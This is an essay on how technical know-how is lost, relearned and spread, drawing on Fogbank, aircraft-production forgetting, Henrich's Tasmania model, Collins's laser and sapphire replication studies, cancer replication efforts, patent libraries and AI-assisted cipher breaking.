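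The NNSA recognised the danger at the start and planned to open a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime and consider a substitute material. It did little of this on time. Work at the pilot plant lapsed after 2003 when the money went to other weapons programmes, and the agency dropped the substitute because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. Its own review of an earlier warhead had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" was often wrong.

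The new factory opened about a year late, after disputes over safety rules. In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches of Fogbank, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead came out in September 2008, a year behind schedule. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million for solving the production problems, $23 million for developing the substitute after all, and $24 million for keeping the warhead assembly plant ready while it waited.

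The 2009 Los Alamos article *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* explains the technical side in general terms. The new team had followed the old process, but modern purification was more thorough and removed an impurity that the product's quality depended on. The original makers had never documented the impurity or deliberately controlled it. Once the investigators understood its role, they could control it, and they ended up knowing more about Fogbank than the original makers had.

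In *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), a list of answers reprinted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency denied losing the recipe and described the trouble as normal for a new factory, made worse by retirements. The two accounts disagree less than they appear to, since both say that experienced staff had gone and that the agency had to rebuild production from nothing. If the Los Alamos explanation is right, the recipe lacked the crucial fact because nobody had ever known it, so fuller records of what the makers believed they were doing would not have supplied it. Continuous production might have revealed it, since workers would probably have noticed the product getting worse soon after someone changed the purification.

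Relearning the process took about two years, which is what the NNSA had originally allowed for perfecting it in the new factory. The factory started up around the spring of 2006, and the agency later said it had been producing Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. The programme was late mainly because the factory was late. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by a group critical of nuclear weapons spending, argues that the episode proves existing maintenance programmes are enough, provided managers give such problems priority. One recovery by a well-funded agency with its own laboratories is weak evidence for a general rule, but it shows that a technique with few records and almost no surviving experts can be recovered within a few years.

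### Forgetting in aircraft production

Factories can also lose know-how gradually, without closing. Lanier Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) studied the labour Lockheed needed to build each L-1011 TriStar airliner. Economists had long known that the labour needed per aircraft falls as a factory gains experience. But Lockheed's rose again when production slowed in the mid-1970s, which should not happen if experience only accumulates.

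Benkard's model therefore lets experience decay. In simplified form, next month's experience equals δ times this month's experience, plus the number of aircraft built this month, where δ is the share of experience that survives a month. Benkard estimated δ at about 0.96, so Lockheed lost roughly 4 percent of its accumulated experience each month, which compounds to 39 percent in a year. Staff turnover, layoffs and tasks that workers seldom repeated could all have contributed.

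At a steady rate of production, experience stops growing once each month's losses equal that month's gains. At δ = 0.96, it levels off at 25 months' worth of output. A factory making two aircraft a month can never have the experience of more than about 50 aircraft, however many it has built in total. If it slows to one a month, its experience gradually falls towards 25.

Other economists think this overstates the effect. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) reports a reanalysis by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had worked on aircraft costs at McDonnell Douglas, the maker of the MD-80. They found that costs rose slightly around labour strikes there and at Lockheed, but soon returned to normal. They then built a model that included strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft, for which airlines sometimes took parts from unfinished planes. The model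 matched the MD-80's costs closely without any organisational forgetting. When they applied it to the L-1011, forgetting mattered much less than earlier work had suggested.

The strike evidence is weaker than the evidence on shortages. Managers and supervisors kept working during the strikes, often on the production line, and the workers came back afterwards. Lockheed's slowdown lasted much longer and involved layoffs, so it put more of the factory's knowledge at risk. The critics also had to use a substitute measure of parts shortages for the L-1011, because Lockheed's own data were not available. The 39 percent figure is best read as a high estimate for one product at one firm. Both sides agree that the effect exists but disagree about its size.

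### Henrich's model of skill loss

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a reason why a whole society might lose a skill even though everyone tries to learn from the best. He assumes that learners try to copy the most skilled person they know, and that most of them end up worse than that person. A few do better, through luck or a useful mistake. A large population has more of these exceptions, so its best member is usually further above the average.

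The model uses these symbols:

- z is a person's level of skill, z̄ is the population's average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next.
- N is the number of people who learn the skill and can be copied by others.
- α (alpha) measures how hard the skill is to copy. The most common result of copying an expert is a skill level α below the expert's.
- β (beta) measures how widely learners' results vary.
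- ε (epsilon) is a mathematical constant, about 0.577.

Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Its average lies βε above its most common value. Call the most common value in the present generation m. The average is then

z̄ = m + βε.

A known property of this distribution is that the best of N people will, on average, have a skill level of

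m + β(ln N + ε),

where ln is the natural logarithm. This rises with N, but slowly. Everyone in the next generation now copies that best person. Their most common result is α lower, and their average is again βε above the most common result, so the new average is

m + β(ln N + ε) − α + βε.

Subtracting the old average, m + βε, gives the change:

Δz̄ = β(ln N + ε) − α.

The first term is the gain from having an exceptional person to copy, and α is the loss from copying imperfectly. The two balance when the population is exactly

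N\* = e^(α/β − ε),

where e is about 2.718. Above N\* the average skill improves, and below it the skill declines.

A hard skill with α = 8 and β = 1 has a threshold N\* of e^7.423, or about 1,670 learners. With 4,000 learners, ln N is 8.29, so average skill rises by 8.29 + 0.58 − 8 = 0.87 each generation. With 800 learners, ln N is 6.68, and average skill falls by 0.74 each generation. The same 800 learners can meanwhile get better at an easier skill. If α is 5 and β is the same, the threshold is only about 83 learners, and their average rises by 2.26 each generation.

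The model does not require anyone in the declining population to be careless or less intelligent. In it, even a person who reinvents the lost technique makes no lasting difference, because the next learners lose the gain again. *Model 9*, an online tutorial on Henrich's work, notes that small populations are also more likely to lose practices by accident, for instance when the few people who know one have no pupils. Henrich argued that accidents alone would not selectively eliminate the most complex skills or keep useful ones from returning.

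### Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, across land that the sea flooded between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived in the 18th century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres away had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets, spear-throwers and sewn bark canoes.

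Some of the difference seems to be due to lost techniques. Bone tools appear at Tasmanian sites at least 18,000 years old. At Rocky Cape, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from 3:1 7,000 years ago to 15:1 4,000 years ago, and then bone tools vanish from the record. Fish bones disappear about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans later reported that Tasmanians were amazed to see them catch fish and refused to eat it. Tasmanians probably also stopped making warm sewn clothing, perhaps because they had made it with the bone tools. Stone tools, however, improved slightly over the same period, as the model predicts for an easier skill.

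Henrich started with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He left out children, older people and one sex, since men and women did different work, and arrived at a pool of about 800 learners. Before the flooding, the pool would have included people on the mainland. He did not measure α or β for any Tasmanian tool, so the case shows that the model could produce a history like this one, but it is not a test of the model's numbers.

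He also compared Tasmania with other places to check whether its cold, wet climate might have made the missing tools pointless. The people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar or harsher climate and had fishing spears, nets, bows and sewn clothing. They were more numerous than the Tasmanians and stayed in touch with groups to the north. The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off northern Australia with little outside contact, had tools for getting food that were about as simple as the Tasmanians'.

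### Objections and experiments

Archaeologists dispute several of the losses. The archaeologist Everett Bassett suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich replied that the lack of fishing would still need an explanation. Other archaeologists think the Tasmanians stopped making some tools because the tools were no longer worth the effort.

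The anthropologist Dwight Read raised a version of this objection in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, first published in 2006, where he asked whether the Tasmanians' technology was simply adequate for their needs. Read (2012) later argued that neither the Tasmanian evidence nor data on fishing tools from Pacific islands support the model. In his view, hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on how risky their food supply is and how often they move camp.

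In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and three colleagues disputed both the model's assumptions and its evidence. They argued that people in small societies often learn crafts from their parents rather than from the best expert, and that population size predicts little once a model allows for this. Henrich had already calculated that if people copy the best expert only part of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes more slowly but the threshold stays the same.

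His calculation, however, works only if children lose nothing when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as when copying an expert, and half of all learning comes from parents, the gain from copying exceptional people is half as large while the loss is the same. The threshold population for the easy skill above then rises from 83 to almost 7,000. That is more people than lived in Tasmania, where many simple skills survived for thousands of years. So the model's predictions depend heavily on who teaches whom and how well, which archaeologists can rarely observe.

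In a 2013 laboratory experiment, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether larger groups preserve skills better. People played a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. They first watched demonstrations of how to draw a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then practised over a series of rounds in which they could see other players' scores and study how a player they chose had worked. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen, improved on it more often and were more likely to retain both skills.

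Read and Andersson, who criticise the model, list this experiment among the evidence its supporters cite. The game shows that group size can matter when learners can tell who is best and are free to copy them. But it assumes those conditions, and Vaesen's group doubts that they hold in small societies, so the game cannot show what happened in Tasmania. A later experiment by Derex and Robert Boyd further complicates the role of size. Groups whose members were only partly in contact developed more complex solutions than groups in which everyone could see everyone else, because the partly separated players explored more varied approaches.

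### What cheap storage can and cannot prevent

Cheap text and video would protect best against the kind of loss that Henrich described. If learners can always watch a recording of the best performer who ever lived, each generation starts from the same standard, and small losses no longer build up. The protection is weaker for bodily skills, because a recording can't correct a learner's mistakes, and text and video offer no protection if nobody wants to learn.

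Storage helps less when nobody knows which conditions to record. Even a complete archive of Fogbank production would probably not have listed the impurity as important. But if the makers had taken and kept routine measurements of the old materials, the new team might have found the difference sooner. Cheap storage makes it practical to keep such data without knowing which will matter. A false theory is harder to guard against, because archives preserve it along with everything else. The best protection is to test often whether the technique still works.

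Lack of practice remains a problem even for organisations that keep careful records. In a magazine issue on the subject, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes how it preserves documents at its research centre and is changing how it teaches staff about weapons. A team with only the archive would still have to rebuild the habits and division of work that Benkard's factory was losing.

Computer code is a special case because people can copy it exactly, so Henrich's α and β are both zero for the file itself. Programs can still stop working when the machines or other software they depend on change, and the people who wrote them may leave without explaining their choices. Someone with a copy of an open-weight AI model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, can keep using it without any of the skill that went into training it. Training the next model, however, depends on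 people and practice, so an organisation could lose that ability even if it kept every file.

Forgetting is therefore an unreliable protection against a dangerous technique. Some scholars have argued that even nuclear weapons could be uninvented if the people with the necessary skills had no successors. But people who try to revive a technique know from the start that it once worked, and they can compare their results with any surviving sample. The Fogbank team had both advantages, along with a budget that few groups could match, and needed about two years in the new factory.

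## What happens when scientists try to copy published experiments

Scientists who try to copy a published experiment already have most of what the colonial saltpetre-makers lacked. If they still fail, either the published account leaves out something they need or the original result was wrong. Collins studied two cases in which other laboratories eventually got the same result, so the earlier failures can't be explained by a wrong original result.

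### The TEA laser

In the early 1970s, Collins studied the TEA laser, which runs on carbon dioxide at ordinary air pressure. Higher pressure gives a gas laser more power, but electricity tends to jump through dense gas in a single arc instead of spreading evenly as the laser requires. A Canadian defence laboratory solved this problem in 1968 but kept the laser secret until announcing it in early 1970. The equipment was small and cost between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had built the simpler of the two main designs could build another in a few days.

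*The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) describes seven British laboratories, two government and five university, that had built a TEA laser or were trying to in the summer of 1971. Collins interviewed their staff, then visited the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. Apart from the inventors, every laboratory in his study learned from one that already had a working laser, by visiting, telephoning or exchanging staff. Many laboratories still failed after a visit and had to go back with more questions. Twice, people tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built a laser, and both attempts failed.

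The lasers' makers could not say which details mattered because they did not fully know. One developer had four contradictory theories of how the more advanced design worked. A member of the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's laser depended on an electrical property of its transformer that people then thought was insignificant, and he noticed this only because of his earlier experience.

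Makers could also insist on things that did not matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining. A group that tried this found it impossible, and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Meanwhile, another British laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one built a working laser using lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

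Secrecy made copying even harder. The British universities saw one another as rivals. None of them refused a visit, but some showed visitors only part of the equipment, or answered questions truthfully and volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always includes enough to prove the result, but never enough for someone else to repeat it. Most of the help within Britain came from a defence laboratory that was too far ahead to worry about competition. Helping others also took a lot of time. One of the inventors travelled 86,000 miles in the year after the announcement, and his development work stopped while he did.

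### Twenty years of failed sapphire measurements

In Collins's later case, repeating the result took much longer. A team at Moscow State University under Vladimir Braginsky had reported for about 20 years that sapphire has a very high quality factor, or Q, a measure of how long a material rings after it is struck. Their best figure was 400 million. Physicists wanted such a material for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, so groups at Caltech, Stanford, Glasgow and Perth in Australia tried to repeat the measurement. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that nobody outside Moscow got above about 50 million until the summer of 1999.

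Some Western physicists doubted the Russian figures, or suspected that the Russians had special crystals grown for military use. But mistakes in this experiment nearly always make Q look too low. The crystal hangs in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, where any friction makes its vibration die out sooner and very little could make it last longer than it should.

In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow team spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then worked in Glasgow for a week. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow team spent three weeks trying 20 ways of hanging it, but never measured a Q above 20 million. When they told him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him because they had watched him work. He returned in the summer of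 1999 with another crystal, and after a week of long days they measured a Q of more than 100 million. One of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

The team thought the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a figure after a morning of consistent readings, but Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days. He also saved time by accepting a poorer vacuum for trial runs, which halved the pumping time, and by using a much shorter loop of thread. His thread was fine silk, while the Glasgow team had used steel piano wire. The silk needed a trace of grease, which Checkhov sometimes supplied by running the thread behind his ear. Only some people's skin produced the right kind of grease, so the team recorded in the laboratory notebook whose they had used.

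Some of this was already in print. Braginsky's book mentioned the importance of a fatty film, such as pork fat, and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short loop. But a reader could easily take the drawing for a rough diagram, and the Glasgow team had used a different grease. The team could have read both details without realising how much they mattered.

Missing know-how caused only part of the twenty-year delay, as Collins says, and the Western groups had been trying to repeat the measurement for only some of that time. The Cold War and the later poverty of Russian science had also kept the two sides apart. Contact with Moscow may not have been essential, since an Australian group briefly reported its own successful measurement, using tungsten wire, in July 1999.

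### Why authors leave out what copiers need

Collins used the sapphire case to classify the knowledge that a laboratory visit can pass on but an article does not, and four of his categories are relevant here.

- Concealment: authors keep some tricks to themselves, or the journal has no room for them.
- Mismatched attention: a new experiment has countless details that might matter, and the author and the copier worry about different ones. The author does not think to mention the length of the thread, and the copier does not think to ask.
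- Things that are hard to show in text: one Glasgow physicist judged the grease by the look of the band that the thread left on the crystal. He could recognise the right amount but could not put a figure on it.
- Things the author does not know: people may do something essential without realising it. The laser-builders' transformer is an example, and so is the impurity in Fogbank.

A fifth category covers abilities that people may never be able to explain. It played no major part in the sapphire case because both teams had the same scientific background.

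A longer, more candid article would solve the first problem and reduce the second, and video might help with the third. The fourth will remain until somebody discovers the missing factor, because authors cannot describe something they have not noticed.

Collins also suggested that authors should report how many attempts their first success took, and how many a practised experimenter still needs. Scientists who expect to copy an experiment in a morning will give up too soon. One physicist told him that helium-neon lasers take so much patience to start that nobody would believe they worked unless they already knew it. Reliable news that someone has succeeded can therefore help others copy an experiment, even without instructions, because it gives them a reason to keep going.

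### The cancer biology project

Collins's two studies covered a small number of laboratories. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) gives figures for a much larger set. The project ran from 2013 to 2020 and set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. The team read each paper and its supplements closely and tried to write a protocol complete enough for another laboratory to follow.

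They could not do this for any of the 193 experiments without asking the original authors. For 17 experiments they needed only a few clarifications, such as the catalogue number of a product. Another 137 needed "some" or "moderate" clarification, and 39 needed "strong" or "extreme" clarification.

The team therefore had to approach the authors of every paper, and the answers varied widely.

| How helpful the original authors were | Experiments | Share |
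|---|---|---|
| Extremely or very helpful | 79 | 41% |
| Moderately or somewhat helpful | 36 | 19% |
| Minimally helpful | 17 | 9% |
| Not at all helpful, or no reply | 61 | 32% |

Some authors tracked down former colleagues and sent more than the team had asked for. Others questioned the value of replication and declined to help. One laboratory answered a request for details by saying it had used "a standard procedure". Authors who received long lists of questions were only slightly less helpful than those who received short ones, so the extra work does not explain most of the refusals.

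Complete protocols often failed to work as written, even after outside experts had reviewed them. Laboratories started 76 experiments and found that 51 needed changes, but they made all the necessary changes in only 21 of those. One team needed to track tumours in mice by the light the tumour cells gave off. The tumours grew but the team could detect no light, so it selected brighter cells, ran a pilot study to find better timing, and finished the experiment. Another team could not get enough of its cells to take up a gene, even with advice from the original researchers, and eventually stopped.

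The project completed 50 experiments at about $53,000 each. The studies that were published took an average of nearly four years from selection to publication.

The 50 completions out of 193 don't measure how often copying succeeds, because the project dropped some workable experiments so that it could afford to finish others, and legal agreements over materials delayed some of the work. Where a protocol failed, the original finding may also have been wrong. The finding that no paper was sufficient is more solid, but it applies to exact copying, which the team attempted so that the comparison would be fair. Someone who only wants a similar effect can fill many gaps with their own laboratory's usual methods, as the project did when it had to.

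### How much of the missing detail could be written down

Much of this evidence can also be explained more simply by scientists writing incomplete instructions. The details missing from the cancer papers were mostly ordinary facts, such as product numbers, cell counts, volumes and dates, which helpful authors could supply when asked. Authors gain little from writing full instructions, so they may leave out a great deal that they could easily have explained. Collins himself thinks that Polanyi "made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling, 2010, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*). Economists have also questioned how loosely their colleagues use the idea. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) offered a "skeptical economist's guide" to it.

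The laser literature partly supports this view. The early articles were mainly claims to have been first. A later one gave scale drawings, photographs, part numbers and instructions for making a special tool. An American university laboratory set out to build a laser from this article, but began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements. When Collins wrote, nobody knew whether the laboratory would succeed.

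Copying also gets easier with time, as it did for PCR. As scientists come to understand an experiment, they can write down things that its first users did without thinking, and companies may start selling the equipment ready-made. By 1974 two or three firms were selling TEA lasers, and one British laboratory bought one after failing to build its own. The cancer project waited more than a year for a legal agreement to obtain a piece of DNA that the original researchers had offered, then remade the DNA itself and deposited it with Addgene, a repository from which other laboratories can order it.

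Experiments can be hard to copy for reasons other than incomplete writing. The cancer experiments often needed changes even after the original researchers had answered every question, and the laser-builders could not have described a factor they thought unimportant. Better writing could probably fill most of the gaps in a typical paper. But a single gap that nobody knows about can still stop the work, so the number of missing details is a poor guide to how hard an experiment is to copy.

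### A test of Collins's claims in psychology

Collins developed his account mostly from physics, before scientists began routinely sharing their data and protocols online. In *Replication After Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2025) checked his account against 16 recent studies, mostly in psychology, that Dutch public funders had paid researchers to replicate. They interviewed all 16 lead researchers and about 20 colleagues, and watched the work on six of the replications.

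The researchers' experience supported his claim that instructions are not enough. Many expected to follow the original procedure, then found they had to consult the original authors. One thought the paper she was copying was well reported, but said her team could not have repeated the analysis without talking to its authors. Modern protocols had the same weakness. One laboratory manager was using a recent protocol written for many laboratories to share, and still needed a video call with its authors to go through it.

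The researchers also had to learn some skills by practice. In one study, the experimenter had to be cold and strict enough to stress participants. A new assistant learned this by imitating her supervisor, who liked trainees to go through the procedure as participants first.

Collins's account of how scientists settle disagreements fitted less well. He argued that they can get stuck in an "experimenters' regress", in which they need to know the correct result to judge whether an experiment was done properly, but need a properly done experiment to know the correct result. Collins and Evans argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy* that in new areas of research, scientists can choose between conflicting results only by judging who is competent. The psychologists tried to avoid this by agreeing in advance on what would count as success. One team debated whether at least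 50 or 75 percent of participants had to behave as predicted, and chose 75. Agreeing in advance did not prevent every argument, and researchers in one multi-laboratory study agreed about their data but disagreed about whether to call the result a replication.

These interviews are better evidence that scientists copying an experiment need to ask questions than that they need personal training, because a conversation resolved many of the difficulties. Brenninkmeijer and colleagues also focused on the passages most relevant to Collins's work, and did not count how many of the projects would have failed without outside help.

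A larger psychology project offers a statistical hint that skill matters. Its organisers rated in advance how much expertise each replication would need. *A theory and methodology to quantify knowledge* finds that replications rated as needing moderate or high expertise mostly produced effects close to zero. Those rated as needing little expertise did not show this pattern, although the original results had looked similar in both groups. The replicators may have lacked the necessary skill, but the original results of difficult experiments may also be false more often.

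### The copiers these studies miss

One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working TEA laser. The copy did not work, they could not explain why, and they gave up. Collins heard about them but left them out of his sample because they had only recently entered the field. Groups that gave up earlier, or read the article and never started, would have been even harder to find. Studies of people who eventually succeeded therefore make copying look easier than it is. The cancer project is less prone to this problem because it chose its experiments in advance and reported what happened to all of them.

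Studies can also miss people who succeed quietly. Collins found his laboratories by asking each one to name others, a method that would miss an isolated group working only from articles. He also sent a questionnaire to every British physics department, checked grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original articles. These searches found three, four and one of his seven laboratories respectively, and no new ones. If the searches were independent of one another, and isolated groups were as easy to find as the rest, the three together would have found about four in five isolated groups. British universities probably had few such groups, but all three searches could have missed a private company.

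Collins concedes that someone could reinvent the TEA laser without reading about it. He cites a British defence laboratory and a French one, both of which built the more advanced kind within about six months of the Canadians.

Most of the copiers in these studies also had someone they could ask, so they had little reason to spend years working from the text alone. Their experience shows that contact is the usual way to learn a new technique, and probably the quickest. We can't tell from it how long a capable group would need if it had to keep its work secret and could not ask anyone.

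## Access costs: what happens when public knowledge becomes easier to reach

The laser-builders and cancer researchers could usually telephone someone who knew how. Most readers have only the text to rely on, and many potential readers never find it. Making public knowledge easier to reach might therefore bring in new users, even if nothing new is discovered. Economists have tested this in cases where only the ease of reaching the knowledge changed.

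### Mokyr's account of the Industrial Revolution

The economic historian Joel Mokyr uses access costs to help explain why industrial growth began in 18th-century Europe and continued. New techniques mostly combine older ones, so inventors need to find out what other people already know. According to Mokyr (2024) in *Culture vs Institutions in the Great Enrichment*, economies had stagnated earlier partly because people who studied nature seldom dealt with people who made things. Reformers of the period wanted to make existing knowledge cheap and easy to reach, as well as to discover more.

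Scientific societies, Masonic lodges and coffee houses brought manufacturers and scholars together. Manufacturers could ask about a particular problem, and scholars learned which problems needed work. The post also improved when a postal employee, Ralph Allen, set up direct routes within England. Before that, almost all letters within the country had to pass through London.

Books and magazines reached people who did not belong to a society. The French *Encyclopédie* of Diderot and d'Alembert described craft methods that masters had previously taught mainly to their apprentices. Its alphabetical order let readers look up a process without knowing how the trade was organised. The French academy's *Descriptions des Arts et Métiers* covered one industry after another in more than 13,000 pages. In Britain, the cheap *Mechanics Magazine* printed details of patents that readers otherwise had to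 pay to consult in a government office.

Readers also need to know whom to believe. Mokyr argues that it became safer to rely on strangers because scientists who published false results risked their reputations. The American colonists could easily get plenty of instructions for making saltpetre, but they had no easy way to tell which were right.

Mokyr thinks publication was not enough. France produced the better technical books, but Britain led the early Industrial Revolution because it had more skilled craftsmen. A French physician wrote the most detailed book on coal mining. England had Europe's largest copper-smelting industry, yet historians have to rely on continental writers for descriptions of it.

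Mokyr cites studies that found more patents and exhibition prizes in places with more societies, and more modern industry in places with better access to the *Encyclopédie*. But prosperous towns full of curious people would have founded societies and bought encyclopedias even if access had no effect. Better evidence comes from cases where access changed for reasons unrelated to a town's wealth or curiosity.

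### Patent libraries

Inventors who want a patent have to publish a description of their invention. Before the internet, however, anyone who wanted to search all American patents had to visit the Patent Office in Washington or a designated library. There were only 20 of these libraries in 1975. By 1997 the office had added enough that every state had at least one.

Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared the areas around 45 libraries that joined the scheme with those around 267 similar libraries in the same states that did not. All of these libraries already held government documents for the public. In the five years after a patent collection arrived, inventors within 15 miles produced about 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 residents than the comparison predicted, an 18 percent increase. With other comparison groups, the increase ranged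 from 8 to 20 percent. The effect was weaker beyond 15 miles and disappeared beyond 50, about the farthest people would commute.

The details suggest that inventors were learning from what they read. The increase was largest in chemistry, where patents show the exact structure of a compound. Chemists in an earlier survey said that reading patents saved them 25 hours on an average invention, while electrical engineers said it saved them three hours. More than half of the increase came from patents with a word that inventors elsewhere had already used but local inventors had not.

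Some libraries may have applied to join because local inventors were becoming more active. But patenting around them had not been rising any faster beforehand, and librarians gave other reasons for applying, including an annual training course in Washington. Honolulu also joined before San Francisco. When Furman and colleagues compared early joiners only with libraries that joined later, the increase was still 13 percent. Chance is a bigger problem, because the margin of error around the 18 percent estimate runs from almost nothing to about a third.

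Furman and colleagues reported in a 2018 version of the paper that the boost from a local patent collection disappeared once the internet arrived, presumably because people could then search patents from their desks.

An average can hide a few very large effects. By 1980 the drug company Pfizer had tested more than 2,000 compounds for a better antibiotic and was close to giving up. Its chemists then came across a Yugoslav firm's patent at the Patent Office for a molecule with the properties they wanted. Pfizer already had the staff, laboratories and a strong motive to develop such a drug, and lacked only the information in that patent. It applied to patent a slightly modified version within six months of the publication of the patent held by the Yugoslav firm, Pliva. Pfizer later licensed Pliva's drug and sold it as Zithromax, which became one of the world's best-selling antibiotics.

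### German science books

In 1942 the US government seized German-owned copyrights and began to license American publishers to reprint German science books. The reprints had the same content as the originals, so the programme made the books easier to buy without making them easier to understand. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) used this programme to measure the effect of price. The sample was 283 books on chemistry and mathematics, according to NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018).

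Switzerland was neutral, so its copyrights were not affected, and Biasi and Moser used Swiss books in the same two fields as a comparison. They found that prices of the German books fell by about 25 percent and that citations to them in English rose by 67 percent relative to the Swiss books. Copies reached poorer libraries, and citations grew most in the places that gained copies. The number of new PhDs and of patents drawing on the books also rose.

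Biasi and Moser also report that each 10 percent cut in price was associated with 43 percent more citations. Using this as a general rule would be unwise because it predicts an increase of more than 100 percent for the average price cut of 25 percent, well above the 67 percent in the main comparison.

The main doubt is whether Americans would have used these books more anyway. Publishers presumably chose titles they expected to sell, and the war changed what scientists worked on. Biasi and Moser therefore also compared how often authors writing in English and authors writing in other languages cited the same German book, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. This accounts for books that were becoming more popular everywhere, but it cannot rule out that American scientists had a special wartime need for the books publishers chose.

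### New Wikipedia articles

Only one of the three studies, Thompson and Hanley's *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), could assign access at random. The researchers paid PhD students to write articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. The topics came from graduate courses at leading universities, so the knowledge was already in textbooks. The students wrote 43 articles of about 240 words each. The researchers uploaded a random half in January 2015 and withheld the rest.

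Thompson and Hanley measured how closely the wording of new chemistry papers matched each Wikipedia article, because scientists rarely admit to using Wikipedia and citation counts would have missed its influence. The wording of papers published three to nine months after the uploads moved towards that of the uploaded articles and away from that of the unpublished ones. The number of papers most similar to an uploaded article rose by about 7 percent, from which they estimated that each upload influenced roughly 250 papers to some extent. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated the average change at one meaningful word in 830, so the influence on most papers was slight.

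Random assignment rules out most of the doubts about the other two studies. However, the measure is hard to interpret, because a chemist can borrow a phrase without changing anything in the laboratory. The effect was strongest in the introductions to papers and weakest in the methods sections, where it was barely distinguishable from chance. Scientists may have planned their experiments before the articles appeared, so a longer study might have found a larger effect. Demand also mattered, since a second set of 45 articles, on econometrics, attracted so few readers that the researchers could not measure any effect.

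A press release, *New study shows the surprising power of Wikipedia in science* (2017), announced that developing countries benefited most. Later versions of the study found the opposite, with the clearest effect among scientists in the richest quarter of countries. Thompson and Hanley suggest that readers used the articles as a guide to journal papers, which are easier to obtain in rich countries. The topics also came from course lists at Harvard, MIT, Berkeley and Cambridge, so they may have suited chemists in rich countries better.

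### Undiscovered public knowledge

Sometimes all the necessary facts are in print but nobody has put them together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge". His best-known example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off the blood supply to the fingers and toes.

Swanson noticed that medical researchers had reported two sets of findings separately:

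- People with Raynaud's tend to have thicker blood, stickier platelets and blood vessels that narrow too readily.
- Fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner, platelets less sticky and blood vessels less inclined to narrow.

Together these findings suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. The two groups of researchers understood their own results well but did not read or cite each other's work. The fish oil papers did not mention Raynaud's, so a search for that term would not have found them, and a reader had to suspect the connection before knowing what to look up.

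Somebody still had to test Swanson's hypothesis. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a trial that randomly assigned 32 patients to take either fish oil or olive oil. According to ConsumerLab, which reviews research on supplements, fish oil may modestly delay symptoms in the cold for people whose Raynaud's has no underlying cause, but there is little sign that supplements help when another disease causes the condition. So the link Swanson drew from the literature was worth testing, but it did not lead to a cure.

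### Old ciphers and new AI models

In 1809 a French general, Auguste de Marmont, was sent a coded military briefing. A French Army journal printed a reproduction in 1969, but nobody managed to read the whole letter for another 57 years. In autumn 2026 Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave a blurry scan from the journal to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general-purpose AI model. The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026) reports that the model transcribed the symbols and broke the code, tasks normally done by different specialists.

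People solved dozens of other historical ciphers in the same few weeks. In *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026), Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, told AFP that people had used AI to crack most of the list since mid-September. Until then, the people working in the field had been scholars and devoted hobbyists.

A patent that nobody has read is unused knowledge. The inventor has already explained the invention, so a reader only has to get hold of the patent and understand it. The undeciphered letter was an unsolved problem, because anyone could look at the symbols but nobody alive knew what all of them meant. A better index would have helped people find the letter, but someone would still have had to break the code. Swanson's example falls between the two, since the facts were known but the conclusion was not.

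AI did the skilled work on the ciphers itself. That work had needed someone with the right combination of skills and enough interest to spend time on it, so the ciphers don't show what happens when knowledge only becomes easier to access. AI can also help people reach unused knowledge. The Straits Times, which carried the same AFP story, mentions projects to read 10 million pages of Hebrew and 14,600 pages of Latin from Notre Dame. Specialists had the skill to read many of those pages, but there were too many to get through.

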